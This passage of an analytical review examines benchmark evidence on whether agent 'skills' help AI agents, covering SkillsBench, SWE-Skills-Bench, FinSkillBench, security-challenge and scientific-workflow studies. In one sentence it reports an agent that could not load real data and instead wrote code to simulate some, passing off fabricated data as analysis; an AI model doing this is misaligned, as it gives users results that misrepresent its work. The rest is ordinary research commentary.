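|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 34.2% | 86.1% | 51.9 | 79% |
| Manufacturing | 1.0% | 42.9% | 41.9 | 42% |
| Cybersecurity | 20.8% | 44.0% | 23.2 | 29% |
| Natural science | 23.1% | 44.9% | 21.9 | 28% |
| Energy | 29.5% | 47.5% | 17.9 | 25% |
| Office work | 24.7% | 42.5% | 17.8 | 24% |
| Finance | 12.5% | 27.6% | 15.1 | 17% |
| Media production | 23.8% | 37.6% | 13.9 | 18% |
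| Robotics | 20.0% | 27.0% | 7.0 | 9% |
| Mathematics | 41.3% | 47.3% | 6.0 | 10% |
| Software engineering | 34.4% | 38.9% | 4.5 | 7% |

Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to training data, which includes a lot of code and mathematics but little on tasks such as harmonising clinical records. A skill can therefore add more in healthcare than in programming.

The table gives this plausible explanation only weak support. If scarce training data were the main cause, the fields where agents do worst alone should gain most. Manufacturing fits this pattern, but healthcare and software engineering start at almost the same score and end up 47 points apart. Finance has the second-lowest starting score and a below-average gain. Across the 11 fields, the correlation between starting score and lift is only about −0.3. The starting score is also a rough stand-in for the amount of training data, since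 a task can be hard for other reasons. A proper test would measure how often the relevant procedures occur in the training text.

The healthcare figure is also fragile. It rests on two tasks, which Evaluating Evals identifies, and one of them is the protein spreadsheet. If that task's verifier worked the same way in the first release, much of the healthcare gain, the largest in the table, could depend on whether the agent stored its formula results. The current version counts both tasks under natural science.

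Field is a coarse label. The most improved task in the current version, llm-prefix-cache-replay, belongs to software engineering, the field that gained least in the first release. A task's field may matter less than whether the task depends on a specific detail that the agent can't work out from the files it has.

### SWE-Skills-Bench: public skills in real repositories

*SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the low figure for software engineering on a much larger scale. It matched each of 98 public programming skills from a marketplace with a real GitHub repository, fixed at one point in its history. A language model read each skill and wrote ten programming tasks that should call for it, and another prompt turned each task's acceptance criteria into tests. An agent's score is the share of tests it passes, so partly correct work earns partial credit.

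The team ran all 980 tasks with and without the skill in four setups, for a total of 3,920 pairs of runs. The setups were GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi-K2.6 in Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), and Kimi-K2.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code. In runs with the skill, a command at the start of the prompt loaded the full instructions, so the agent couldn't overlook them.

The average score rose from 76.6% to 76.9%, and no setup changed by as much as one point. In 69% of the pairs, the score was the same with and without the skill. Both runs passed every test in 1,313 of these pairs, which left no room to improve, but in another 1,398, both runs failed the same tests.

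Han and colleagues classified each skill by its ten score differences, one per task. If a skill has no effect, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative. They therefore tried all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of plus and minus signs and counted how many gave an average at least as far from zero as the real one. They called the effect significant when fewer than 5% did. Four skills helped by this test, two did harm, and 92 had no detectable effect.

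Some of the six may have passed by chance, since with 98 skills and a 5% threshold, up to about five could pass even if none of the skills had any effect. The evidence is most convincing for the skill covering Viper, a Go library for reading program settings. It raised the score by 17.7 points, with gains in all four setups. Agents used Viper in all 40 runs with the skill, but in only 20 of 40 without it. In the other 20, they wrote their own settings loader, which often failed the tests.

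In the Viper result, the agents evidently knew the library already, because they chose it unprompted half of the time. The skill helped by making them use it every time, but it didn't fill a gap in what they had learned from their training data.

Han and colleagues conclude that a skill's value depends on the setup. For example, 40 of the 98 skills switched between helpful and harmful when Kimi-K2.6 moved between Codex and Claude Code. However, the team ran each task only once per condition, so random variation would often flip the sign of effects near zero. The evidence is clearer for a skill covering the testing tool Vitest. It raised GPT-5.4-mini's score by 41 points, because without it the agent installed Vitest in only four of ten tasks. In the other three setups, the agent installed Vitest in nine or ten tasks without the skill, and the skill made no reliable difference.

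The source of the skills is a more likely reason for SWE-Skills-Bench's small gains than the choice of models. On SkillsBench, skills raise GPT-5.4 Mini's score by 11.5 points and Kimi K2.6's by 20.6, both in OpenHands. SkillsBench's maintainers favour good skills and tasks that benefit from them, while SWE-Skills-Bench started from the skills available on a marketplace. SWE-Skills-Bench's tasks also come with detailed acceptance criteria that the tests follow, so the skill is less likely to be the only place where a rule appears.

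The result is more striking because the tasks were made to suit the skills. But the study tested programming, with fairly small models and machine-written tests that, as Han and colleagues acknowledge, may miss some intended behaviour or favour particular solutions. It provides little evidence about whether skills would help with a hospital's or a factory's own procedures.

### How many skills, and how long?

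SkillsBench tasks vary in the number of skills and the amount of text they come with. In the first release, Li and colleagues concluded that two or three skills work best and that focused instructions work better than comprehensive ones.

| | Lift, first release | Lift, current version | Tasks, current version |
|---|---|---|---|
| One skill | 17.8 | 18.0 | 23 |
| Two or three | 18.6 | 19.0 | 43 |
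| Four or more | 5.9 | 10.1 | 21 |
| Compact text | 17.1 | 19.0 | 22 |
| Standard | 10.1 | 21.5 | 22 |
| Detailed | 18.8 | 14.5 | 38 |
| Comprehensive | −2.9 | 0.7 | 5 |

Tasks with two or three skills gain at most one point more than tasks with one, which is too small a difference to matter. Tasks with four or more gain less in both releases. The results for skill length are less stable. "Detailed" skills had the largest lift in the first release but the second-smallest in the current one. "Comprehensive" skills had the smallest lift in both, but the current figure covers only five tasks.

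These rows cover different tasks, so they don't prove that shortening or removing a skill would help. An author may supply five skills because the job has five difficult parts, and such a job is easy to fail even with good advice. The tasks with standard-length text also leave more room for improvement, because agents without skills pass only 19.8% of runs on them, against 37.6% on the tasks with compact text. Normalised gain, which adjusts for this, is slightly higher for compact skills, at 30% against 27%.

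The agent can also see more skills than the task's folder contains. Zhang and Long report that in 155 of 184 OpenHands runs with skills, the catalogue listed 48 of the harness's own skills before the one to seven that belonged to the task. Four tasks also contain a folder named after a job title, such as senior-data-engineer, and some files in these folders are unfinished placeholders. None of those four tasks gained more than 12.1 points, though Zhang and Long found no evidence that the placeholders did harm.

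To find out whether shorter skills work better, researchers would have to give the same agents the same tasks with a long skill and with a shortened version of it. Until then, a short skill is a sensible default mainly because it uses fewer tokens.

### The Vals AI board

The most recent broad set of SkillsBench scores comes from Vals AI, a company that tests language models. Its leaderboard, updated on 19 November 2026, ranks 36 entries by their score with skills. Thirty-five entries use the same version of OpenHands, and one uses Codex. Each model attempts every task three times with skills and three times without.

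DeepSeek V4.1 Flash leads with 69.8%, ahead of Grok 4.5 (66.0%) and Gemini 3.7 Flash (65.9%). GPT-5.5 follows with 62.6% in Codex and 62.2% in OpenHands, and Claude Fable 5.1 has 61.6%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is also one of the cheapest models on the leaderboard, at $0.09 per task compared with $4.52 for Fable 5.1.

Vals AI displays the lift for ten models. Subtracting it from the score with skills gives the score without them:

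| Model | Without skills | With skills | Lift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 26.1% | 51.5% | 25.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 27.3% | 51.3% | 24.0 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 31.1% | 54.3% | 23.2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 19.3% | 40.6% | 21.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.9% | 49.1% | 21.2 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 44.9% | 65.9% | 21.0 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 30.4% | 50.0% | 19.6 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 19.1% | 38.1% | 19.0 |
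| GLM 5.3 | 29.6% | 47.5% | 17.9 |
| Grok 4.6 | 38.2% | 55.8% | 17.6 |

These ten models gained an average of 21 points, but the average for the whole board may be well below that. The list is sorted from largest gain to smallest, so it may be only the top ten. If so, every other model, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Fable 5.1, gained 17.6 points or less.

### Has the lift shrunk as models improved?

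The average lift from curated skills was 16.2 points in the benchmark's first release and is 16.6 in the current version, while the average score without skills rose by almost ten points. But the maintainers prefer tasks that benefit from skills, which could hide a decline. If models learn to do a task unaided and a new release replaces it with a harder one, the average lift can stay the same even though the skill for the old task no longer helps.

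In Zhang and Long's data, skills raise scores by 22.0 points in an archive of early runs and by 15.6 points in later runs, although the scores without skills are nearly equal. A change of harness could explain most of the difference. All the early runs used the model companies' own harnesses, while most of the later ones used OpenHands. For the three models tested in both kinds of harness, the average gain is 20.9 points in their own companies' harnesses and 15.3 points in OpenHands.

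Comparing models within one harness avoids this problem. The current version includes 15 models run in OpenHands. The four that score above 40% without skills gain 10.6 points on average, and the eight that score between 25% and 40% gain 19.3. The stronger models have less room to improve, but skills also eliminate a smaller share of their failures, about 20% against 28%. The three weakest models gain 13.2 points, so the benefit seems to be largest for mid-range models. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026), a separate evaluation, also finds larger relative gains for the smaller Claude, GPT and Gemini models than for the bigger ones.

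This suggests that the lift on a fixed set of tasks will fall as models improve, but the evidence is limited. On the Vals AI board, Grok's lift fell from 21.3 points in version 4.3 to 17.6 in version 4.6, while its score without skills doubled. Gemini 3.7 Flash is a counterexample because it has the highest score without skills of the ten but still gains 21 points. Repeat measurements also vary by more than the differences in lift being compared. Claude Sonnet 4.6 in OpenHands gains 13.6 points in the current SkillsBench results and 21.2 on the Vals AI board. Neither source includes GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

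A better test would run each new model from the same company on the same tasks, with the same skills and harness. It would also have to report the score without skills, because a lift near zero can mean either that the agent didn't need the skill or that the skill didn't help with tasks the agent was failing. *Beyond Gain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports both cases in an earlier version of SWE-Skills-Bench, where 39 of 49 skills produced no gain. For 24 of them, the agent passed every task with or without the skill, and for the other 15 it failed equally often either way.

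Wang and colleagues found the same split when they tested the model Qwen3.6-27B on several hundred public skills. For 82 skills, the model scored full marks on the points that required the skill's content, both with and without the skill. For another 18, it scored zero both times. All 100 have a lift of zero, but the model doesn't need the first 82, while improving on the other 18 would take a better skill or a better model.

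## Does the gain come from the written instructions or from the code?

In FinSkillBench, a benchmark of investment-management tasks, most of the gain from skills comes from the code. SkillsBench withholds instructions and code together, but FinSkillBench also tests agents with only the documents and agents with only the tools. Documents alone raise the average score from 0.366 to 0.422, and tools alone raise it to 0.561. Agents with both score 0.528, less than with tools alone. But none of these agents could run their own code, so the result may not apply to coding agents.

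### Twelve investment tasks with computed answers

*FinSkillBench* (Bek, Bok and Sun, August 2026) introduced the benchmark, and *Knowledge or Calculator?* (Bek, Bok and Sun, October 2026) added the separate tests of documents and tools. Five of the benchmark's 12 subtasks involve building portfolios, such as dividing money among 30 US stocks within a client's limits. Four involve risk, such as estimating what a portfolio would lose in a market crash. The other three involve company accounts, such as calculating standard warning signs of manipulated earnings. Each task has a date, and the agent may use only information available by then.

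Bek and colleagues computed the right answers in advance, for example with a numerical optimiser, and hid them from the agent. A program marked each answer from 0 to 1, usually with partial credit. Each model attempted 660 tasks per condition, 100 for each accounting subtask and 40 for each of the other subtasks. The researchers tested nine models but left Phi-4 out of the comparison because it never finished a task. The other eight made 5,280 attempts per condition.

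Each of the three skills covers one field and contains tested Python scripts and a SKILL.md file of procedures, formulas and common mistakes. The team wrote the skills for the benchmark, so they fit its tasks closely.

| Condition | Documents | Domain tools | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | No | 0.366 |
| Documents only | Yes | No | 0.422 |
| Tools only | No | Yes | 0.561 |
| Both | Yes | Yes | 0.528 |

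In every condition, the agent can fetch the task's data, look up figures in company filings and submit an answer. It has 12 turns, and in each turn it calls tools and reads the results. Each model attempts each task once per condition. In a fifth condition, the agent writes its own skill and scores 0.371.

### Splitting the gain

The four averages give two separate effects and an interaction, which measures how far the combined result departs from their sum:

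- Documents: 0.422 − 0.366 = 0.056
- Tools: 0.561 − 0.366 = 0.195
- Interaction: 0.528 − 0.422 − 0.561 + 0.366 = −0.089

Agents with both the documents and the tools score 0.528, which is 0.089 less than if the two effects added up (0.366 + 0.056 + 0.195 = 0.617). The value of each part therefore depends on what the agent already has. Adding the documents raises the score by 0.056 for an agent with neither part, but lowers it by 0.033 for an agent that already has the tools. Adding the tools raises the score by 0.195 for an agent with neither part and by 0.106 for one that has the documents. Averaging each part's effect over the two orders in which they can be added attributes about 0.15 of the total gain of 0.162 to the tools and about 0.01 to the documents.

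The gain from tools depends on what the agents could do without them. Bek and colleagues list every tool in the main harness, and none of them runs code that the agent has written. Without the domain tools, a model has to optimise a 30-stock portfolio by reasoning in text, whereas Claude Code or OpenHands could write a short Python program. The 0.195 therefore compares having tools for calculation with having none, and tested helper functions may add much less for an agent that can program. A condition with an ordinary Python interpreter and no domain tools would provide the baseline needed to measure how much they add.

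### Why both together scored below tools alone

Bek and colleagues attribute the shortfall partly to the 12-turn limit. Finding and reading a document uses up turns that the agent could have spent on calculation. On stress testing, for example, giving the agent the documents as well as the tools lowers the score from 0.469 to 0.281.

The turn limit probably doesn't fully explain this. Agents with the full package averaged 7.3 turns, compared with 7.5 for agents with neither part. Most of the attempts that ran out of turns came from two models, Phi-4 and grok-4. The other seven models ran out in fewer than 4% of their attempts in the main conditions.

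The full package adds the documents, but it also changes how the agent runs the code. In the tools-only condition, the agent calls a function such as the portfolio optimiser directly. With the full package, it has to run a script in the skill's folder through a separate script-running tool.

A scheduling fault also caused false timeouts in 61% of gpt-5.4's script runs, compared with under 1% for every other model. Correcting this fault and some marking errors raises gpt-5.4's score with both parts from 0.520 to 0.680. That adds 0.02 to the eight-model average, less than the 0.033 gap.

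The documents may have reached the agent incomplete, because the harness delivered at most 4,000 characters of them, or about 1,000 tokens. That is a fifth of the recommended maximum for a skill's instructions. A smaller follow-up with four models removed the limit, and its results imply a gain from documents of roughly 0.1. The models and tasks also differed, so removing the limit may not explain the different result.

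Given these problems, the interaction is weak evidence that documents harm an agent with good tools. It may mostly reflect how this harness delivers them. On two of the accounting subtasks, agents did best with both documents and tools. A cleaner test would give agents the same directly callable tools with and without the documents.

### Risk identification and stress testing

The averages combine tasks that need very different kinds of help:

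| Task | Neither | Documents | Tools | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 0.023 | 0.382 | 0.029 | 0.332 |
| Portfolio with constraints | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.629 | 0.505 |
| Stress testing | 0.017 | 0.086 | 0.469 | 0.281 |

In risk identification, the agent ranks up to five of a portfolio's main risks and gives each a type. For example, one portfolio has 15% in each of four financial companies, so the list should include sector concentration. In August, Bek and colleagues thought agents without skills scored near zero because most couldn't complete the calculations in time. The October results contradict this explanation. Tools that do the calculations raise the score by only 0.006, while documents without any tools raise it by 0.359.

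Stress testing shows the opposite pattern. The agent estimates how much a portfolio would gain or lose in a given scenario, such as a fall in interest rates. For each stock, the reference program multiplies the stock's sensitivity to each market factor by the size of that factor's shock, sums the products, and adds a sector adjustment. The portfolio's result is the weighted average of its stocks' results. With 19 stocks and six factors, this takes 114 multiplications before the weighting. A document can explain the method, but the model still has to do the arithmetic. An estimate off by one percentage point earns 70% of the marks for this part of the answer, and one off by more than 3.1 points earns none.

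On another task, extracting standard figures from company filings, all four conditions score between 0.676 and 0.681. Every agent has the filing look-up tool, which performs most of the task.

### Why a model shouldn't retype 900 numbers

An optimiser needs a covariance matrix to choose a portfolio. This is a table of how the returns of each pair of stocks vary together, and for 30 stocks it has 30 × 30 = 900 entries. The task prompt shows only the table's size, but the agent can fetch the full version. If the agent has to pass the table to an optimiser as text, the model must retype all 900 numbers. In pilot runs, Bek and colleagues found that the retyped numbers differed from the originals in the last few digits, and that this changed the best portfolio.

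An invented case with two stocks shows how a small slip can matter. The share of the first stock that gives the lowest risk is

w₁ = (σ₂² − σ₁₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2σ₁₂)

where σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of the two stocks and σ₁₂ is their covariance. With variances of 0.0400 and 0.0410 and a covariance of 0.0398, the first stock gets 0.0012 / 0.0014 = 86% of the money. If the model types 0.0399 instead, the stock gets 0.0011 / 0.0012 = 92%. An error of a quarter of a percent in one input has moved six percent of the portfolio. Under FinSkillBench's marking rule for portfolios without constraints, the answer would score 0.58 instead of 1. The effect is this large because the two stocks are nearly interchangeable, so the optimiser has little reason to prefer one mix to another.

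The skill's scripts avoid the problem because the agent only requests a script, and the harness inserts the original data without passing it through the model. *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (2025) calls this pass-by-reference, as opposed to pass-by-copy, in which the model receives or writes out the data.

Models can also omit or repeat material when they make long copies. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked two models to copy a sequence of identical items into a tool call. The copies were exact up to 420 items for one model and 448 for the other. Beyond that, one model left out whole blocks and the other repeated material, and neither tool call produced an error. These limits may not apply to a covariance matrix, because its entries differ from each other, which should help a model keep its place.

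A coding agent can sometimes avoid retyping the matrix without a specialised helper function, by writing a program that reads it from a file. But the agent has to recognise that it should do this, and a skill can include an instruction to do so.

### What the rescoring changed

After the main run, Bek and colleagues checked the agents' records and found three marking rules that depended partly on how an answer was presented. In risk identification, the marking program accepted only the exact names of four risk types, which the skill's document lists word for word. An agent that described the right risk in other words got no credit, although according to the August paper, reasonable alternative wordings would earn partial credit. In a related test, 85% of the labels given by agents without the document were not on the accepted list, compared with 34% for agents with it.

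In stress testing, the prompt gave shocks as whole percentages, but the marking program required the answer as a fraction. The task didn't state which to use, and the answer's field name even ended in "pct". An agent that correctly calculated a loss of 3.2% and wrote −3.2 instead of −0.032 was marked wrong. The third rule took marks off for unrequested fields in a task about setting up the optimiser, and correcting it changed that task's gain by only 0.010.

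The team corrected all three rules for every model and recalculated the gain from the full package, using the six models that didn't have severe problems running the tasks:

| | Original gain | Corrected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 0.376 | 0.079 |
| Stress testing | 0.321 | 0.181 |
| All tasks | 0.218 | 0.192 |

Nearly four-fifths of the gain in risk identification disappears. The document had helped mostly by giving agents the names that the marking program would accept. Some SkillsBench skills similarly contain a rule that the task's instruction leaves out. The remaining gain of 0.079 is a better estimate of how much the skill helps agents find risks.

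The correction also affects the split between documents and tools. Risk identification makes up 6% of the tasks but contributes 0.022 of the documents' overall gain of 0.056. If the correction reduces that contribution in the same proportion as it reduces the full package's gain, the documents' gain falls to about 0.04. The same adjustment to stress testing lowers the tools' gain from 0.195 to about 0.18, so tools still account for most of the gain.

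Reading what the agents had written revealed these faults, which an earlier robustness check had missed. In that check, Bek and colleagues re-marked every attempt under ten schemes with different tolerances, weights and partial-credit rules, and the package's gain stayed between 0.138 and 0.161. But none of those schemes made the program accept another name for a risk or recognise a percentage.

### A second harness

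Bek and colleagues repeated the comparison in Hermes Agent, a harness from Nous Research, with eight models, six of which were also in the main analysis. They tested only two conditions, one with both the written instructions and the code and one with neither. Scores were higher with skills in all three fields, and the average rose from 0.354 to 0.679, a gain of 0.325, which is twice the gain in the main study.

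The August paper presented the result as a replication with clearly separated confidence intervals. The October paper treats it as descriptive, for two reasons. Removing the tools from Hermes also removed their reference data, so agents without skills had less information. The no-skill run also covered only 20 tasks per subtask, while the run with skills covered all 660 tasks.

The unequal coverage matters less than the missing data. Accounting tasks, which gain least from skills, make up 25% of the no-skill run and 45% of the run with skills. Reweighting the no-skill run to match the mix of fields in the run with skills reduces the difference only from 0.325 to about 0.30. Reweighting cannot correct for the missing data, because no Hermes agent had the data without the tools.

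Agents with both the instructions and the code did much better in Hermes, where they can call the tools directly as functions, than in the main harness. This fits the idea that having to run the tools through scripts hurt these agents' results in the main study, although the change of models could explain part of the difference.

### Text and code in other studies

In FinSkillBench, the tools do calculations that the agent can't do without them. In other studies, the code mainly saves steps, or the agent already has a working command line.

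*SKILL.nb* (2026) stores procedures for using websites as text and turns some of the steps into code. On 258 difficult web tasks, it succeeded on 33.3% with text only, 31.0% with code only and 38.4% with both. The confidence intervals overlap, so the ranking is uncertain, but there is no sign that the two parts interfere with each other. The code-only version couldn't return to the written procedure when its code failed, a particular disadvantage on websites. Using both took about 36,000 tokens per success, compared with about 57,000 for text alone.

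Code mattered far more in *Compile Away Uncertainty* (2026), which tests a system that turns its skills into programs. Without the component that writes the programs, success in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, fell from 98.3% to 53.5%, and token use rose more than sevenfold. These chores follow a few fixed patterns, which suits reusable programs. The system is also designed to depend on that component, so the result doesn't show how well a system built around written instructions would do.

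*LH-Bench* (2026) removed only the written instructions and left the agents' tools in place. The agents had to turn website designs into working code, and judges rated their work from 1 to 5. Instructions raised the average rating by 0.87 for Codex, 0.15 for Claude Code and 0.05 for Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. Codex improved most at checking that its website could be built. Without the instructions, it rarely previewed its work and revised it. This is an example of instructions helping an agent that already has the tools, but it comes from only seven pairs of runs.

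Instructions add less when the agent already has the same information. In *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026), skill files lowered the average success rate by 0.027 when the agent also received exactly the documents it needed. When the documents came from an ordinary search, which could miss some, skill files raised the rate by 0.031. None of the increases for individual models was statistically significant.

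For laboratory equipment, the split between instructions and code also affects safety. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) recommends putting instrument actions in tools and long explanations in skills. The agent can then read how a measurement works without having to write its own code to control the equipment.

### Written guidance in security challenges

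*STRIATUM-CTF* (Hugglestone, Chacko and colleagues, 2026) varied only the amount of written guidance given to an agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the same MCP tools throughout. The agent was tested on 15 capture-the-flag challenges, which are security puzzles solved by recovering a hidden piece of text. It attempted each challenge three times with each of four amounts of guidance, for a total of 180 runs.

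| Written guidance | Tokens | Solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool descriptions only | 591 | 35 of 45 | 77.8% |
| Lessons from earlier sessions | 12,865 | 37 of 45 | 82.2% |
| Structured procedures | 17,253 | 38 of 45 | 84.4% |
| All of these, plus guides to the files | 36,001 | 39 of 45 | 86.7% |

*When Skills Don't Help* (Chacko, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed these runs as a test of skills. The guidance wasn't in skill files, and all of it entered the context window at the start rather than in stages. The success rate was 8.9 percentage points higher with the fullest version of the guidance than with tool descriptions alone (95% confidence interval −6.8 to 24.6).

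That interval includes both zero and 16.2 points, the average gain in SkillsBench's first release. The study therefore can't distinguish guidance that does nothing from guidance that helps as much as a typical curated skill. The title, *When Skills Don't Help*, overstates this result. Chacko and colleagues write that they haven't demonstrated a zero effect.

The challenges also left little room for improvement, because the agent solved nine of the 15 in every run, whatever guidance it had. On the other six, its success rate rose from 44.4% with tool descriptions alone to 66.7% with all the guidance, but the difference is still not statistically significant. Failures fell from ten to six, a 40% reduction, compared with about 25% for curated skills in the current SkillsBench.

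This comparison is also fragile, because three of the four extra successes came from one challenge. Without that challenge, the totals are 35 and 36 of 42. The data are about as consistent with a large benefit on a few challenges as with no benefit.

Chacko and colleagues argue that even if the 8.9-point gain is real, working without the guidance is the rational choice, because the fullest version uses about 60 times as many tokens of documentation. That depends on how serious a failure is. An extra 35,000 tokens may be worth using to avoid an hour-long run that ends without an answer. Runs with the fullest guidance were also about three minutes shorter on average, because fewer of them ran out of time.

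### Can feedback replace guidance?

Chacko and colleagues propose the "feedback-bandwidth" hypothesis to explain the small gain. Written guidance should matter less when tools respond quickly, give the same response to the same action, and return structured output, because the agent can then learn what works by trial and error.

This hypothesis is plausible, but the 180 runs can't test it because all four conditions had the same tools and therefore the same feedback. The high success rate without guidance could come from informative tools, easy challenges or a model that already knew the methods. Hugglestone and colleagues acknowledge that their design measures only the effect of the documentation. A direct test would compare structured tools with a plain command line, each with and without written guidance. If the hypothesis is right, guidance should help more with the plain command line.

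The results also show a limit to feedback. One challenge needed an approach that wasn't apparent from the tools, and the agent never solved it without the structured procedures. It succeeded in two of three runs with those procedures and in one of three with all the guidance. Error messages can help an agent correct a method it has already chosen, but they may not help it find a different one. Similarly, an agent can't calculate which names for risk types the marking program in FinSkillBench accepts.

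*A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) varied the feedback given to agents that wrote control programs for a simulated robot and revised them after seeing what happened. Across five tasks, the initial programs succeeded 3% of the time. After revision, the success rate was 25% when the agent received a report on the whole attempt, 36% with a report on each robot movement, and 52% with a report on each meaningful step, such as locating an object.

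The reports on individual movements covered the shortest periods, but they left out steps such as locating an object. In a wrench-hanging task, an agent that received only a report on the whole attempt kept adjusting the robot's final reach, when the mistake was an earlier wrong estimate of the position of the wrench's ring. Reports on each step revealed that mistake and raised success from 7% to 90%. For packing syringes, where the final position showed what had gone wrong, the report on the whole attempt worked best, with 90% success compared with 50% for reports on each step.

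## Which errors do skills prevent, and which do they cause?

Written instructions work best against errors caused by a missing fact, such as a field's convention or the name of the right function. Tested code prevents calculation errors and keeps an analysis from changing between runs. Neither does much to prevent faulty interpretation. Skills also cause errors, most often when the agent copies an example or default from the skill into a task that needs something else.

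| Error | Can instructions prevent it? | Can code prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown field convention | Yes, if the author wrote it down | Yes, if the function applies it |
| Misuse of specialist software | Often, with a working example | Yes, for the operations it covers |
| Wrong output format | Yes | Yes, if the function writes the file |
| Corrupted numbers | Only by pointing to a safer method | Yes, if the data bypass the model |
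| Skipped steps | Partly, since the agent may ignore them | Yes, for steps inside one function |
| Analysis that changes between runs | Partly, by fixing the main choices | Yes, if the agent uses the same settings |
| Faulty interpretation | Partly | Rarely, beyond printing a warning |

### Programs that run but give wrong results

When agents fail at data-driven discovery, they usually write programs that run but are wrong in substance, "often because they misuse discipline-specific tools", according to *Scientific Agent Skills* (Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which presents a library of 163 research skills. The paper cites *ScienceAgentBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) for this finding, a benchmark of 102 data-analysis tasks drawn from 44 published papers.

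ScienceAgentBench examined 50 failed attempts by each of two agents, both using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In 29 of one agent's failures and 30 of the other's, the program ran but gave a wrong result. That is 59% of the failures, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 49% to 68%, so the sample alone is weak evidence that most failures are of this kind. The benchmark's main results are better evidence. With background knowledge from experts, the stronger of the two agents wrote programs that ran on 86.3% of tasks but succeeded on only 34.3%. Programs that ran therefore account for 52.0 of the 65.7 percentage points of failure, or 79%.

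The explanation about misused tools has less support. In *ScienceAgentBench*'s examples of such failures, one agent couldn't load the real data and wrote code to simulate some, and another couldn't build a graph neural network and substituted a simpler network that fitted the data poorly. The paper links misused specialist tools mainly to programs that crash, and doesn't count how often they lead to wrong results.

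Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, but newer models fail in much the same way. For SkillsBench's first release, Li and colleagues sorted failed runs by what the tests reported:

| Failure | Without skills | With skills | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete files, but wrong values | 1,184 | 819 | −31% |
| Some required parts missing | 243 | 156 | −36% |
| Out of time | 367 | 328 | −11% |
| No output, wrong format or faulty code | about 390 | about 370 | −5% |

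The last row follows from the published percentages. The two conditions had nearly the same number of runs, so the counts are comparable. About 70% of the net reduction in failures came from having fewer files that were complete but contained wrong values. However, the table sorts failures by symptom rather than cause. A wrong value could come from a convention the agent didn't know, a corrupted input or a coding error, and each needs a different remedy.

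### Field conventions

Many scientific conventions are well documented but easy to overlook in a particular analysis. Kassis and colleagues give four mistakes that produce plausible code and an invalid result, each with a rule from one of their skills:

| Mistake | Rule in the skill |
|---|---|
| Making many comparisons without correcting for their number | State which correction was used |
| Treating 100 cells from each of three mice as 300 replicates | Count the mice, so n = 3 |
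| Processing all treated samples on one day and all controls on another | The effect can't be recovered |
| Reading a genome position that counts from zero as if it counted from one | Positions in this library count from zero |

The second mistake can make a chance difference between two groups of mice look like a discovery. The standard error of a mean is σ/√n, where σ is the spread of the measurements and n is the number of independent measurements. If the cells within each mouse were identical, using the 300 cells as n instead of the 3 mice would make the standard error ten times too small.

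Code can apply the correct sample size or coordinate system automatically. It can't fix the third experiment, because nobody can tell from the data whether the treatment or the day caused the difference. A skill can help there only if the agent reads it before anyone processes the samples, or if it leads the agent to report that the question can't be answered from the data.

Kassis and colleagues haven't tested whether installing their skills improves an agent's scientific work, so these rules show only which errors a skill could prevent. SkillsBench has measured the effect of some skills. In one task, the agent must find flooded rivers, and the skill specifies the Log-Pearson Type III distribution, which the US Geological Survey uses as its standard for estimating how often floods occur. In the first release, the success rate rose from 2.9% to 80.0% with the skill. Part of this gain may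 come from the skill's definition of a flood, which the task's instruction leaves out.

### Turning a research question into valid settings

Balis, Orzechowski and colleagues (2026) tested conventions more directly in *From Research Question to Scientific Workflow*. Their system analyses data from the 1000 Genomes Project, a catalogue of human genetic variation. If a researcher asks for rare variants on chromosome 3 in British people, for example, the model has to turn the request into settings that the software accepts, including GBR, the project's code for the British sample. Ordinary code then builds the workflow, so the same settings always produce the same workflow.

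The test used 150 requests, and an answer counted as correct only if every setting was right. Two "vocabulary" skills list population codes and gene positions. Two "strategy" skills cover data sources and link research topics to genes and types of analysis. A fifth skill explains how to interpret requests.

| Model | No skills | Strategy only | Vocabulary only | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 27.4% | 40.0% | 70.7% | 62.0% |
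| GPT-5.4 | 39.3% | 48.7% | 78.7% | 80.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.0% | 57.3% | 80.0% | 83.3% |

Most of the gain comes from the two vocabulary skills, which are lookup tables. Adding the other three skills gives Claude Opus 4.6 five more correct answers and GPT-5.4 two more, but GPT-4.1-mini gets 13 fewer. The extra text may have distracted the smaller model.

The results also depend on what the request leaves unsaid. Each cell below gives the score without skills and then with all five:

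| Request | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact codes | 60% → 100% | 67% → 100% | 57% → 100% |
| Common names | 37% → 100% | 70% → 100% | 80% → 100% |
| Implied genes or regions | 0% → 70% | 0% → 63% | 10% → 87% |
| Missing or invalid details | 20% → 20% | 30% → 68% | 37% → 65% |

(The last row combines two groups of 30 requests, and its scores are calculated from the overall scores.) The models may have heard of the implied genes even though they scored near zero on them. A request about breast cancer susceptibility requires the exact start and end positions of BRCA1 and BRCA2 in one version of the human reference genome, which few people could recite. The tables solve this problem completely when a request uses familiar terms, but help less when the model has to infer what the researcher means or notice that a term is invalid.

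The skills cover the same vocabulary as the answer key, so the test measures translation into known terms. It doesn't show that the resulting analysis answers the researcher's question. Balis and colleagues ran only three requests through to a finished workflow, and the settings were right in all three.

### Specialist software

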